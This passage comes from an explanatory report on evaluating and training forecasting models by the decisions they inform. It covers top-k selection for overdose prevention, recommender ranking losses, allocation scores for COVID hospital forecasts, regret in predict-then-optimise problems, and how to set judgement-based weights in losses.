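| Rare | 80 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 8 |

With a budget of three, ranking by the mean selects the three rare sites. Over 10,000 simulated periods, this selection had an average BPR of 0.231, compared with 0.625 for the three steady sites. In about 73% of periods, none of the rare sites has any events, so their BPR is zero. In the remaining periods they have 80 events or more, but BPR can't go above 1, so one period with many events can't make up for several with none.

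The algebra shows which ranking is best for BPR. Write D for the total at the best k sites in hindsight. The agency's choice has no effect on D, so the expected BPR of choosing S is a sum with one term per site:

E[BPR] = Σ E[yᵢ / D], summed over the sites in S

The best choice is therefore the k sites with the highest expected share, E[yᵢ / D], rather than the highest expected count. Heuton and colleagues use a similar method, which they call the ratio estimator. They draw many simulated outcomes from the model, divide each site's count by the total over all sites in the same draw, and average the results. Dividing by the total at the best k sites in each draw would be exactly optimal and no harder to compute. In the nine-site example, both methods choose the steady sites.

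Three rare sites have an expected total of 24 events and three steady ones have 21, so an agency that wants to reach as many people as possible over the years should rank by the mean, choose the rare sites and accept a lower average BPR. Measuring the shortfall as a difference, D − Σ yᵢ, instead of a ratio makes the mean optimal again, because the expected shortfall is E[D] − Σ E[yᵢ]. BPR gives every period the same weight whether it had 30 events or 300, which is reasonable for somebody who has to show decent coverage every year or wants to compare performance across years of very different severity. If each death counts the same whenever it occurs, the example is at least as much an argument against averaging BPR over periods as against ranking by the mean. Dividing the total events reached in all periods by the sum of the best possible totals would avoid the problem.

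Under the unweighted pairwise error rate, one site should rank above another if it is more likely to have the higher count. A frequent site has a higher count than a steady one 65% of the time, and both usually have higher counts than a rare one, so the best order is frequent, steady, rare. Under the weighted pairwise error, the expected loss from ranking i above j exceeds that of the opposite order by E[yⱼ] − E[yᵢ], so the best order follows the means: rare, steady, frequent. Each type of site therefore comes first under one of three losses, even though the forecast is perfect and does not change.

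### Overdose deaths and whooping cranes

Heuton and colleagues then tested whether training a model for BPR helps. Their main application is forecasting opioid overdoses. Health agencies can distribute naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and strips that detect fentanyl, but both work best in small, high-risk areas. A preregistered trial in Rhode Island has already used a measure like BPR to judge such forecasts. The second application is the whooping crane, an endangered bird. A flock winters in the Aransas refuge on the Texas coast, and ecologists need to decide where to send observers or put cameras.

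| | Massachusetts | Cook County (Chicago area) | Aransas refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to choose from | 1,620 census tracts | 1,328 census tracts | 1,338 squares, 500 metres wide |
| Outcome | Fatal opioid overdoses in a year | Fatal opioid overdoses in a year | Crane sightings in two months |
| Training data | 2011–2018 | 2015–2019 | Winters 2002–2006 |
| Test data | 2020 and 2021 | 2021 and 2022 | Winters 2009 and 2010 |
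| Number chosen | 100 | 100 | 50 |

A census tract has about 4,000 residents on average, and the researchers chose 100 tracts as a realistic budget for a health agency. They used a count regression throughout, with a separate baseline and trend for each site. For overdoses, the inputs included deaths in the tract over the past five years, recent deaths in neighbouring tracts and measures of social vulnerability. An earlier benchmark had found this model among the best for overdose forecasting, so the comparison doesn't start from a weak model.

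They trained the model in three ways. The conventional way maximises the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed counts. The second maximises BPR directly, which the random noise mentioned earlier makes possible. They average the selections over many random draws, so a site near the cut is in the top k some of the time and a small change in its score has a gradual effect. The third, decision-aware maximum likelihood, maximises the likelihood but adds a penalty whenever BPR on the training data falls below a chosen minimum.

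An artificial example shows how the second and third methods can help. Seven sites have average counts of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 100, and the task is to choose the five with the highest counts. The model is too simple because it can use only two typical levels for the seven sites. Maximum likelihood assigns one level to the site with 100 and the other to the remaining six. This describes the counts as well as two levels can, but the model cannot distinguish the site with 60 from the site with 10. Training for BPR assigns the higher level to the top five sites and the lower level to the other two. The model then describes the counts badly but chooses the right sites, whereas a model with seven levels could do both well.

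On the real data, the gains were small and uneven. Training directly for BPR raised it by 0.04 in Cook County and by less than 0.01 in Massachusetts, but made likelihoods on the test data much worse in both places. The combined method also chose better tracts than conventional training, with no visible loss of likelihood. For the cranes, direct training gave the best choices of all but a far worse likelihood, while the combined method raised BPR by up to 0.05 with a modest loss of likelihood.

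A gain of 0.04 means reaching four more of every 100 deaths that the best possible choice would have covered, which is worth having if nothing else gets worse. But each overdose test covers only two years, and the result for Massachusetts could mean that changing the training loss helps little when the model is already good. BPR also proved unreliable for choosing among versions of the combined model. When the researchers used it for this on one year of validation data, they picked overfitted versions, so they switched to choosing the version with the highest likelihood among those with an acceptable BPR.

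They name two further limits. They trained and tested at a single k for each task, so nobody knows whether a model trained to choose 100 tracts would be good at choosing 50. They also assume that a site with a higher count is always a better place to intervene. BPR counts the deaths that occurred in the chosen tracts, not the deaths naloxone would have prevented there, and the two could differ if some communities are easier to help than others.

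### What the order leaves out

The drawback of a rank-based loss is that it doesn't depend on the level of the predictions. Model B has a perfect score on every ranking measure in the table, but it would still lead the agency to buy twice the supplies it needs. The models that Heuton and colleagues trained only for BPR are a real example of this problem. They are useful for choosing tracts but, on the artificial data, gave what the researchers call nonsensical likelihoods. Even a pure selection problem can require levels. If the agency could spend its money on something else, it needs to know whether the best two sites are worth visiting at all, and it can't determine that from their ranks.

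The size of the predicted probabilities also matters when the task is to find one item. In *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) consider models that estimate each person's probability of being the source of an epidemic in a contact network. Most papers on the subject report the rank of the true source or whether it was in the top k. These measures don't adequately penalise a model that is confident and wrong. A model that gives 98% to the wrong person and 1% to the true source ranks the source the same as a model that gives them 35% and 34%, but an investigator would want to treat the two predictions very differently. The measures also give no credit for naming a close contact of the true source. The researchers propose two strictly proper scores that account for the probabilities and the distances in the network.

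A second drawback of top-k losses is that they can change abruptly when an item crosses rank k. Model A predicts 6 for site 3. If it predicted 5.9 for site 2, its BPR would be 0.74, but if it predicted 6.1, its BPR would be 1. Raising that prediction further, to the correct value of 9, would not change its BPR. One or two items near the cutoff can therefore decide a comparison, even in a list of hundreds. Unless the budget is fixed, it is worth checking BPR at 80 and 120 as well as at 100.

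Ties need a rule, as Schneider and colleagues mention in a footnote. If a model predicts 5 for both site 2 and site 3, the agency reaches 19 people or 14, depending on which site its software lists first. This is a real problem when models give rounded scores or when many items have little history to distinguish them. In the worst case, the file lists items from the highest outcome to the lowest and the software breaks ties by position, so a model that predicts the same number for everything gets a perfect score. Breaking ties at random and averaging over many draws prevents this. For the tie between sites 2 and 3, it gives a BPR of 0.87, halfway between the two possible results. The pairwise error rate avoids the problem by counting every tie as half a mistake.

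### Does a lower squared error go with a better ranking?

Researchers who build recommender systems first saw their task as predicting the rating a user would give an item, as the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) recounts. For almost two decades, they evaluated systems by the average absolute error or the root of the MSE (RMSE), and RMSE decided the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. But a shop or streaming service usually shows a short list of suggestions and no predicted ratings.

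Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) compared several leading algorithms on top-n recommendation in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*. Improvements in RMSE often didn't produce better lists. A naive, non-personalised algorithm beat some common methods and almost matched the sophisticated ones. Two new variants of existing methods, regardless of their RMSE, made significantly better lists than the other algorithms.

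The naive algorithm's success also points to a weakness in the top-n measures. A handful of very popular items can dominate the results, so a system can score well by suggesting items everybody already knows. Cremonesi and colleagues therefore advise choosing the test items carefully. Switching from RMSE to precision corrected one mismatch between score and purpose, but the new score still might not measure whether users found anything new.

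Since then, researchers have developed training losses that give more and more weight to the top of the list. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) describes the sequence. The earliest systems used losses for single items, such as MSE, which usually gave worse recommendations than later losses. Pairwise losses followed, as smooth substitutes for the AUROC. The softmax loss came next. It turns the scores of all items into probabilities that add up to 1 and penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability of the item the user chose.

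Pu and colleagues state a bound that closely connects the softmax loss to NDCG. The bound is easy to derive when only one item is relevant. If the model ranks that item at position m, then m − 1 other items have scores at least as high, so its softmax probability p can't exceed 1/m. Its NDCG is 1/log₂(1 + m), which is never below 1/m. The NDCG is therefore at least p, so a model that gives the relevant item a high probability can't place it far down the list.

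This still concerns the whole list, but a user may look at only 20 items. *Talos* (2026) argues that whole-list measures differ significantly from top-k accuracy, because top-k accuracy ignores everything after position k. Losses that target top-k accuracy have had mixed results. One, based on part of the area under the ROC curve, was unstable and sometimes did worse than the basic pairwise loss. Another has to estimate the score at the cut-off from a random sample of items, with an average error of 0.18.

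Not all the evidence counts against squared error, however. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared seven versions of EASE, a simple and successful recommender. The versions differed only in the strength of the penalty that keeps the model's weights small. For each version, they estimated squared error and measured recall at 50, which is roughly the share of a user's hidden items that appear among 50 recommendations. Their published figures show how often the two measures agree across the 21 pairs of versions.

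| Dataset | Pairs in the same order under squared error and recall | Recall of the version with the lowest squared error | Best recall of any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 21 of 21 | 0.2625 | 0.2625 |
| MovieLens 20M | 20 of 21, with one tie in squared error | 0.3510 | 0.3510 |
| MSD | 14 of 21 | 0.3475 | 0.3490 |

The exceptions, which Guo and colleagues call minor deviations, make up a third of the pairs on MSD. That is more than minor if the goal is to rank all the models. But picking the version with the lowest squared error would have reduced recall by 0.0015 on MSD and not at all on the other two datasets.

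Two differences can reconcile this with the results from 2010. First, Guo and colleagues compared versions of a single model, which tend to make similar kinds of errors in different amounts, so less error overall usually means less error near the cut as well. The 2010 comparison was between different algorithms, whose errors can fall in different places, like those of models A and C. Second, the squared error covered different items. The Netflix Prize measured errors only on films that users had rated. Guo and colleagues include every item, with a target of 1 for the hidden items that a user had chosen and 0 for all the rest. This is much closer to the task of making a list, because high scores for items the user never chose also increase the loss.

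Pu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that which items a loss includes and how it weights them matter more than whether it squares the errors. They approximate the softmax loss by a polynomial and keep the terms up to the second power, which gives a squared loss over all items with particular weights on the chosen and unchosen ones. They show that this loss is consistent with DCG, meaning that minimising it leads to the best DCG if there is enough data and the model is flexible enough. In their experiments, it ranked items as well as the softmax loss or better, and training was much faster. Squaring alone therefore doesn't explain why squared losses usually do worse in recommender systems, if *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* is right that they do.

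There is also a general limit on how badly a model with a low squared error can choose. Suppose a model picks the wrong k items. For each item it wrongly left out and each it wrongly included, the predictions must have been off by enough to reverse their true order. Adding up these errors, of which there are at most 2k, gives

outcome missed ≤ √(2k × total squared error)

For models A and C, with a total squared error of 20 and k = 2, the limit is 8.9 people. A missed 5 and C missed none. For model B, the limit is 29, which is more than the 19 people at the best two sites, so it doesn't constrain the result. A sufficiently low squared error guarantees a good choice, but the choice can also be good when the error is high. When outcomes are uncertain, the same limit applies to expected outcomes, and it depends only on the avoidable part of the squared error, which comes from predictions that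 differ from the true means.

The guarantee is weak on long lists. With 1,620 tracts and 100 choices, predictions that were typically off by only 0.1 deaths per tract could in principle miss 57 deaths, because the limit allows all the error to fall on the tracts where it does the most harm. Squared error is therefore good enough for a first selection among versions of one model, particularly when there is too little data to measure BPR reliably, but choosing between different kinds of models requires counting what each would have reached at the k that the budget allows.

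## When predictions divide a shared budget

A ranking is enough to pick two sites out of six to visit, but an agency dividing a stock of ventilators among states must also decide how many to send to each. Gerding and colleagues designed the allocation score for this kind of decision. It measures how much need goes unmet because the forecast led the agency to divide the stock badly.

### How the allocation score works

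Suppose there are K units to divide among N places. If place i receives xᵢ units and turns out to need yᵢ, its unmet need is yᵢ − xᵢ, or zero if it has enough. The loss is the total over all places:

s(x, y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ), where Σ xᵢ = K

The next step in the recipe is to find the Bayes act, the division with the lowest expected unmet need. If a small amount of stock is moved from place i to place j, place i would have used it with probability P(Yᵢ > xᵢ), and place j will use it with probability P(Yⱼ > xⱼ). Moving stock to the place that is more likely to run short therefore lowers the expected loss, until every place that receives stock is equally likely to run short. Each of these places then receives the quantile of its own forecast at the same level τ. The budget determines τ because the quantiles must add up to K, whereas in the shop example the costs determined the level.

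The last step subtracts the unmet need that even an all-knowing allocator could not have avoided:

allocation score = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K)

The forecast's loss always equals the smaller of two totals: the units missing in places that ran short and the units left over in places that received too many. A missing unit counts against the forecast only if a spare unit elsewhere could have filled the gap.

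Gerding and colleagues give an example with two places whose needs are forecast as exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. Under an exponential forecast with mean m, the probability that need exceeds x is e^(−x/m), so the two places are equally likely to run short when stock is divided in proportion to the means. With K = 10, the places receive 2 and 8 units, and each has a 14% chance of running short. The actual needs are 1 and 10, so the second place is short by 2 units while the first has 1 left over. Someone who knew the needs in advance could have sent 1 and 9 units, leaving only 1 unit of need unmet, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. With K = 5, the places would receive 1 and 4 units, leaving 6 units of need unmet. The score is 0 because the total need was 11, and no division of 5 units could have left less unmet.

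Doubling both forecasts, to means of 2 and 8, changes neither the division nor the score. With K = 10, the places still receive 2 and 8 units, although the forecast chance of running short is now 37%. The total squared error of the means falls from 36 to 5, but the agency gains nothing from the greater accuracy.

Gerding and colleagues conclude that the allocation score essentially measures whether a forecast gets the relative needs of the places right. This is exactly true in the example because both forecasts have the same shape, but the overall level of a forecast can also matter when need is more predictable in some places than in others. If one place is certain to need 4 units and the other has an exponential forecast with a mean of 4, the best division of ten units is 4 and 6. If both forecasts are doubled, the best division becomes 8 and 2, because the first place is now certain to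 need 8 units.

A single predicted number for each place may not determine how to divide the budget. If a model predicts that two places need 1 and 4 units, an agency with ten units has five to spare and no reason to send them to one place rather than the other. It needs to know how likely each place's need is to exceed the prediction.

### Hospital admissions during the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub for the winter of 2021–22. Each model predicted new hospital admissions 14 days ahead in every state and Washington DC. The researchers imagined an agency with 15,000 units of a medical resource and assumed that each admission required one unit. They chose 15,000 because it would have been too little at the peak of the wave and more than enough before and after it.

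The table compares the allocation score with the weighted interval score, the standard measure, averaged over the states. Lower is better for both. The season covers the 13 weeks for which nine models submitted every forecast.

| Model or rule | Allocation score, 3 January 2022 | Interval score, 3 January 2022 | Allocation score, season | Interval score, season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
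| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |

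On 3 January, hospitals admitted 19,581 people, so at least 4,581 would have gone without however the stock was divided. Of the ten models that made forecasts for that day, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score but the third-worst allocation score. UVA-Ensemble was last on both. An agency relying on JHUAPL-Bucky would have left 1,358 units, or 9% of its stock, in states that didn't need them. With CU-select, the figure would have been 669.

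JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but allocating by them would have sent Pennsylvania and Michigan excess units that Florida and California could have used. CU-select tended to predict too few admissions, which the interval score penalised heavily, but it better predicted the states' relative needs.

A model's score on one day is weak evidence of its overall performance. USC-SI_kJalpha, for example, had the best interval score on 3 January but the worst over the season. The interval and allocation scores agreed fairly well over the season, ranking 30 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. The main exception was JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, which had the best interval score but the fourth-best allocation score.

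The comparison with population is more important for an agency. Only the hub's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams, did better over the season than dividing the stock by population, with an average of 389 against 464. With any of the other eight models, the agency would have left more avoidable need unmet than with a rule that requires no forecast. The interval score couldn't have shown this, because dividing by population produces no prediction to score.

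These averages depend on a few weeks. When admissions are far below 15,000, almost any sensible division meets nearly all of the need. On the first three Mondays of December and the last three of February, every model scored below 500, and the average across models was below 100. The scores were highest when admissions were close to 15,000.

The assumed budget can also affect the models' ranking. For 3 January, Gerding and colleagues tried budgets from 200 to 60,000 units. The ranking hardly changed for budgets near the actual number of admissions, but an equal-weighted average over the whole range moved JHUAPL-Gecko from fourth to second and USC-SI_kJalpha from third to seventh. Most budgets in that range are far above what the states needed, so an agency expecting a shortage should give those budgets little weight.

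Gerding and colleagues state that the decision is hypothetical. One admission rarely means one unit of need for a real resource such as ventilators. The score also doesn't account for fairness, so leaving one state 1,000 units short counts the same as leaving twenty states 50 units short each.

The allocation score is also improper when applied after the fact, because the distributions that the researchers filled in could lead to different divisions from the teams' own. They found that the differences seemed minor in the range between the submitted quantiles but could be severe in the tails. The teams had no reason to focus on relative need either, because nobody had told them about the score. The results are therefore better evidence of how useful these forecasts would have been for allocation than of which team was best at forecasting for it.

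### Regret when an optimiser makes the decision

Software often turns predictions into a decision, as when a delivery firm predicts the travel time on every road and a program finds the fastest route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a loss for such problems, known as the SPO loss:

SPO loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the list of predicted costs, and w*(…) is the best permitted decision for a given list. The dot means multiplying each cost by the amount chosen and adding the results. The SPO loss, or regret, is therefore the true cost of the decision based on the model's predictions minus the lowest possible true cost.

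*Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank* (Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two yes-or-no choices. Suppose they are jobs that a firm can accept or refuse. The first would cost the firm 2, and the second would earn it 5 (a cost of −5). The best decision is to accept only the second job.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted costs | −1 and 1 | 5 and −11 |
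| Total squared error | 45 | 45 |
| Job accepted | First | Second |
| True cost of the decision | 2 | −5 |
| Regret | 7 | 0 |

Model 2's numbers are no more accurate than Model 1's, but both have the right sign, and the sign is all that matters here.

The six-site problem was of the same kind, with the people reached counted as negative costs. Model A's regret of 5 was its SPO loss. Model B had no regret because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number never changes the optimiser's decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the ordinary error rate for yes-or-no labels is another special case of the SPO loss.

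As in top-k selection, ties need a rule. Elmachtoub and Grigas score the model on the worst of the tied decisions, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by predicting a cost of zero for everything, which makes every decision tie.

Even a model that predicts the true average costs exactly usually has some regret. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes and another takes 5 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 12.5. The first route is the better choice, but the second is 5 minutes faster half the time, so choosing the first has an average regret of 2.5 minutes. A model that wrongly predicts 9 minutes for the second route would choose it and have an average regret of 5. The difference in regret, 2.5 minutes, equals the difference between the routes' average times. Liu gives the general result that a model's average regret exceeds that of the true averages by the regret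 it would have if the average costs were certain. An average regret above zero therefore doesn't show that a model is bad, but differences in average regret between models are meaningful.

The optimiser needs only the average costs in these problems because the total cost is linear in them. Unmet need isn't linear, since it stays at zero until the stock runs out, so the allocation score uses whole distributions. Liu also cites problems with several products in which no single set of predicted demands would lead the optimiser to the best order.

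### Whether to train on the decision's own loss

If regret is the evaluation loss, it seems natural to use it as the training loss as well. The practical obstacle is the one that arose with top-k selection, where the loss gave the training procedure no direction to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute called SPO+:

SPO+ loss = max over w of [(c − 2ĉ) · w] + 2ĉ · w*(c) − c · w*(c)

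The SPO+ loss is never lower than the regret, and it is convex in the predictions, which makes it much easier to minimise. In the example of the two jobs, it is 11 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising the expected SPO+ loss also minimises expected regret if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. However, the proof assumes that the distribution is known and that the model can take any form. Under those conditions, minimising squared error would also find the true average costs and therefore the best decisions, so training on decisions can improve on squared error only when the data or the model is limited.

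When only the data are limited, ordinary training can be better. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show why with an example in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*. Someone sees a signal x between −1 and 1 and chooses a decision of −1 or 1 to minimize the decision multiplied by an outcome. The outcome equals x plus noise, so the right decision is −1 when x is positive and 1 when it is negative. The model has the correct form but has to learn where the average outcome crosses zero. If its estimate of that point is off by θ, the expected regret is θ²/2.

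With squared error, the noise averages out over all n cases, and the expected regret is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the data therefore halves the regret. When Hu, Kallus and Mao trained the model on the cost of its decisions instead, regret fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.67) in their simulations, so doubling the data reduced it by only 37%. Regret falls more slowly because two crossing points between the same neighbouring values of x lead to the same decision in every observed case, so training on decisions gives no basis for choosing between them.

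*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to nonlinear costs, such as those of ordering stock. It compares fitting a model by maximum likelihood, fitting it to minimise the cost of its decisions, and using no model but choosing the decision that would have cost least on past data. Maximum likelihood is best and using no model is worst when the model is correctly specified and there is enough data, but the order reverses when the model is misspecified.

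Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so the choice between a decision loss and maximum likelihood depends partly on how wrong the model is. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as a model becomes gradually more misspecified. They split the regret after n cases into a constant, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. The constant is due to misspecification, and more data doesn't reduce it. Training on decisions is never worse than maximum likelihood on the constant or the 1/√n part. But maximum likelihood does better on the 1/n part when the model is right or nearly right, because its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

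Suppose, for illustration, that average regret with n training cases is 0.01 + 1/n for maximum likelihood and 3/n for training on decisions. With 100 cases, maximum likelihood is better, at 0.02 against 0.03. With 1,000 cases, it is worse, at 0.011 against 0.003. The best training loss for the same slightly wrong model can therefore change as the amount of data grows.

Later work has refined this picture without changing it much. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for models that are nearly right, where the error from a wrong model and the error from limited data matter about equally. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) takes the result of Hu, Kallus and Mao to suggest that training on decisions is useful mainly for misspecified models. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample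 Average Approximation* (2026) concludes that nobody should expect one method to be best in every case.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) helps to explain the pattern. It shows that training on regret adjusts predictions in the same direction as training on squared error, once errors that don't affect the decision are filtered out. If an investor must spend a fixed budget in full, for example, overestimating every option's return by the same amount doesn't change the decision, so the filter removes that error. Ignoring harmless errors helps a model that can't fit everything, because it can then better fit what affects the decision. But if the model has the right form, even harmless errors contain information about its parameters, so ignoring them wastes data.

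### Experiments with ranking losses

Mandi and colleagues tested several training losses on a problem from Elmachtoub and Grigas. The task is to find the lowest-cost route across a 5 × 5 grid, where each step goes north or east. The model is always linear, but the true costs depend on the inputs through a polynomial whose degree varies from 1 to 8. At degree 1 the model has the right form, and it becomes more misspecified as the degree rises.

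Their own losses treat each complete route, rather than each step, as an item to rank:

- The pointwise loss squares the error in the predicted total cost of each route.
- The pairwise loss compares the best route with each of the others and penalises the model when it predicts a higher cost for the best one.
- The listwise loss turns the costs of all the routes into probabilities, with cheaper routes getting higher ones, and penalises differences between the probabilities from the predicted and the true costs.

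The table gives the average regret on test data over ten runs, as a percentage of the lowest possible cost.

| Degree | Squared error | SPO+ | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.45 | 15.51 | 15.45 | 16.37 | 15.56 |
| 2 | 10.07 | 10.06 | 10.07 | 10.74 | 10.41 |
| 4 | 10.44 | 7.98 | 19.27 | 8.06 | 7.71 |
| 6 | 15.96 | 16.19 | 72.18 | 9.27 | 8.29 |
| 8 | 28.50 | 33.75 | 178.16 | 12.75 | 12.38 |

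At degrees 1 and 2, squared error did as well as any other loss, as expected from theory. At degree 8, the listwise loss reduced regret by more than half. But building the decision into the training loss didn't always help. The pointwise loss did very badly at high degrees, and SPO+ did slightly worse than squared error at degree 6 and clearly worse at degree 8. Elmachtoub and Grigas had reported that the advantage of SPO+ grew with misspecification on this kind of problem, so its performance seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

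The gains were smaller on two tasks of scheduling jobs around real electricity prices. Squared error led to regrets of 1.91% and 2.46%, and the best decision-based methods reduced them by about a fifth. In a third problem, matching scientific papers, the predictions were so poor that every method had a regret of at least 84%, whatever its training loss.

Training on decisions also has drawbacks that a comparison of regret leaves out. Many methods have to solve the optimisation problem again for every case at every pass through the data. Mandi and colleagues avoid most of this repeated solving by keeping a pool of earlier solutions. In the smaller scheduling problem, solving only 10% of cases afresh cut the time per pass with the listwise loss from 100 seconds to 25, with no increase in regret. The predictions can also become meaningless, as happened with some models trained only for BPR.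 Mandi and colleagues found that mixing the listwise loss with squared error made predictions more accurate but increased regret.

For most projects, this makes squared error or maximum likelihood the better starting point for training, with the decision's own loss kept for evaluation. Training on the decision's loss is worth trying if the model has to stay simple, there is plenty of data and the decision is unlikely to change. The evaluator can then compare both versions by their regret on new cases. The comparison should also include a more flexible model if one is an option, since it may remove the misspecification that made the decision's loss attractive for training. Training for BPR on overdose data brought small gains, which fits this advice because that model was already among the best available.

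Hu, Kallus and Mao add a practical argument for ordinary training: many tools only support a decision. An official who receives predicted needs can question them, combine them with other information or use them again when the budget changes. None of this is easy with numbers that are meaningful only as inputs to the optimiser. There may also be ways to improve the decision without changing the loss. In Liu's example of the traveller choosing between two routes, collecting more data near the point where the better route changes would help most.

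## Choosing and defending weights that are matters of judgement

In the clinic example, test P was the better choice if a missed illness was worse than 7.7 false alarms, and test Q was better otherwise. Nobody can learn from the test results whether a missed illness is that much worse. Every loss in this report includes at least one weight that depends on this kind of judgement, even if the judgement is only to treat all errors alike. Somebody has to choose these weights and explain the choice to people who might have chosen differently.

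### A loss as a translation

Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007), in *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, argue that choosing a loss means translating an informal aim into mathematics, and that the choice can't be the solution of a mathematical problem. Calculating the best loss would require a second loss function to compare the candidates, and justifying the second would require a third, so at some point a person has to decide what counts as a good prediction.

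Their case study shows how much there is to decide. A restaurant chain with data on 154 existing branches wanted to predict the turnover of possible new ones from six facts about each site, such as the numbers of nearby residents and competitors. (The original study is confidential, so Hennig and Kutlukaya made up the story, but the rankings are real.) They compared five methods of fitting a linear formula, testing each method by predicting every branch's turnover from a formula fitted to the other 153. The methods differ mainly in how much a few unusual branches can affect the formula.

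An overestimate can tie up money in a bad branch, while an underestimate can make the chain turn down a good site. Hennig and Kutlukaya decided to treat the two errors alike, though they admit that the effects aren't really symmetric.

They also had to decide how the loss should grow with the size of the error. Suppose one formula is off by 10,000 at one branch and by 10 at another, while a second formula is off by 9,990 and 20. Squared error favours the second formula, although both are off by 10,010 in total. If an error is simply money lost or not earned, absolute error fits better. But a manager who sees after some months that a prediction was badly wrong can change the staff, run a campaign or close the branch, so beyond some point it hardly matters how wrong the prediction was. The chain was able to say where that point lay. It regarded a prediction more than 10% away from the true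 turnover as essentially useless. With c standing for this limit, the loss became

L(y, ŷ) = the smaller of ((y − ŷ)/y)² and c²

Below the limit they kept the square, because the chain preferred usable predictions for many branches to very precise ones for a few.

When the chain ran the comparison, no method came within 10% for a third or more of the branches. The chain then raised the limit to 20%, which four of the five methods met for more than half of the branches. The table shows how far each method's average loss was above the best method's.

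| Method | Squared error | Absolute error | Limit of 10% | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's M-estimator | best | 0.6% | best | 0.8% |
| Least squares | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| MM-estimator | 10.0% | best | 1.0% | best |
| Bisquare M-estimator | 14.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Least median of squares | 15.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |

Least squares ranks second under squared error and last under the loss the chain finally accepted. But many of the gaps are small, and with 154 branches a difference of 1% could easily be due to chance. Huber's method is never more than 0.8% above the best, so a chain that couldn't settle on a loss could have used it without much risk.

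The change from 10% to 20% is harder to defend than the rest of the design. If a prediction that is 15% off is useless, it is still useless even if no model can do better. Hennig and Kutlukaya accepted the change because the first results were clearly unsatisfactory. They mention that the chain may have had a different limit in mind and failed to communicate it. They also warn against changing a loss after seeing the data unless there is an urgent reason.

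### What data can settle

Some parts of a weight are matters of fact. The chain can look up what it lost on branches that closed, and a hospital can count how often a procedure injures patients. These facts can narrow the range of defensible weights, but choosing within that range still takes judgement.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, studied bowel cancer screening by CT scan, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy. They told participants that about 1 colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, a thousand false alarms cause about two perforations, as well as a thousand unpleasant procedures and a lot of worry. Data cannot determine how many perforations are worth risking to find one more cancer.

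Data can't determine whose losses count, either. A hospital manager, a patient and a taxpayer may all have a stake in the same test, and one group can't safely answer for another. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), whose title states its conclusion, asked people to judge trade-offs in using AI for welfare decisions from the perspective of either claimants or non-claimants. In the British part of the study, some participants also predicted the other group's answers and earned a bonus for each prediction within 5 points of that group's average. An evaluator who wants doctors to speak for patients could test in the same way how well doctors predict patients' answers.

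### Asking for the trade-off directly

Asking people is the obvious way to get a weight, but the wording of the question matters. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) explains why it is not enough to ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable a given number of false alarms is. The scale is too coarse to distinguish between similar numbers of false alarms, and the analysis ignores what an answer about 10 false alarms implies about 9 or 11. Most importantly, the question doesn't make clear what people would get in exchange for the false alarms.

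Boone and colleagues put both sides of the exchange in the question. They described a standard scan and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer among 5,000 people. From question to question, they raised the number of extra false alarms from the enhanced scan, up to 4,250, and noted the highest number at which each participant still preferred it. The median was 4,250 for the 72 patients and 1,250 for the 50 health professionals. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the medians were only 22 and 6 per extra person found, so people did adjust their answers to what was at stake. (The polyp figures apply the extra false-alarm rate to everyone screened. Only people without polyps can have a false alarm, which would lower the medians to 16.5 and 4.5.)

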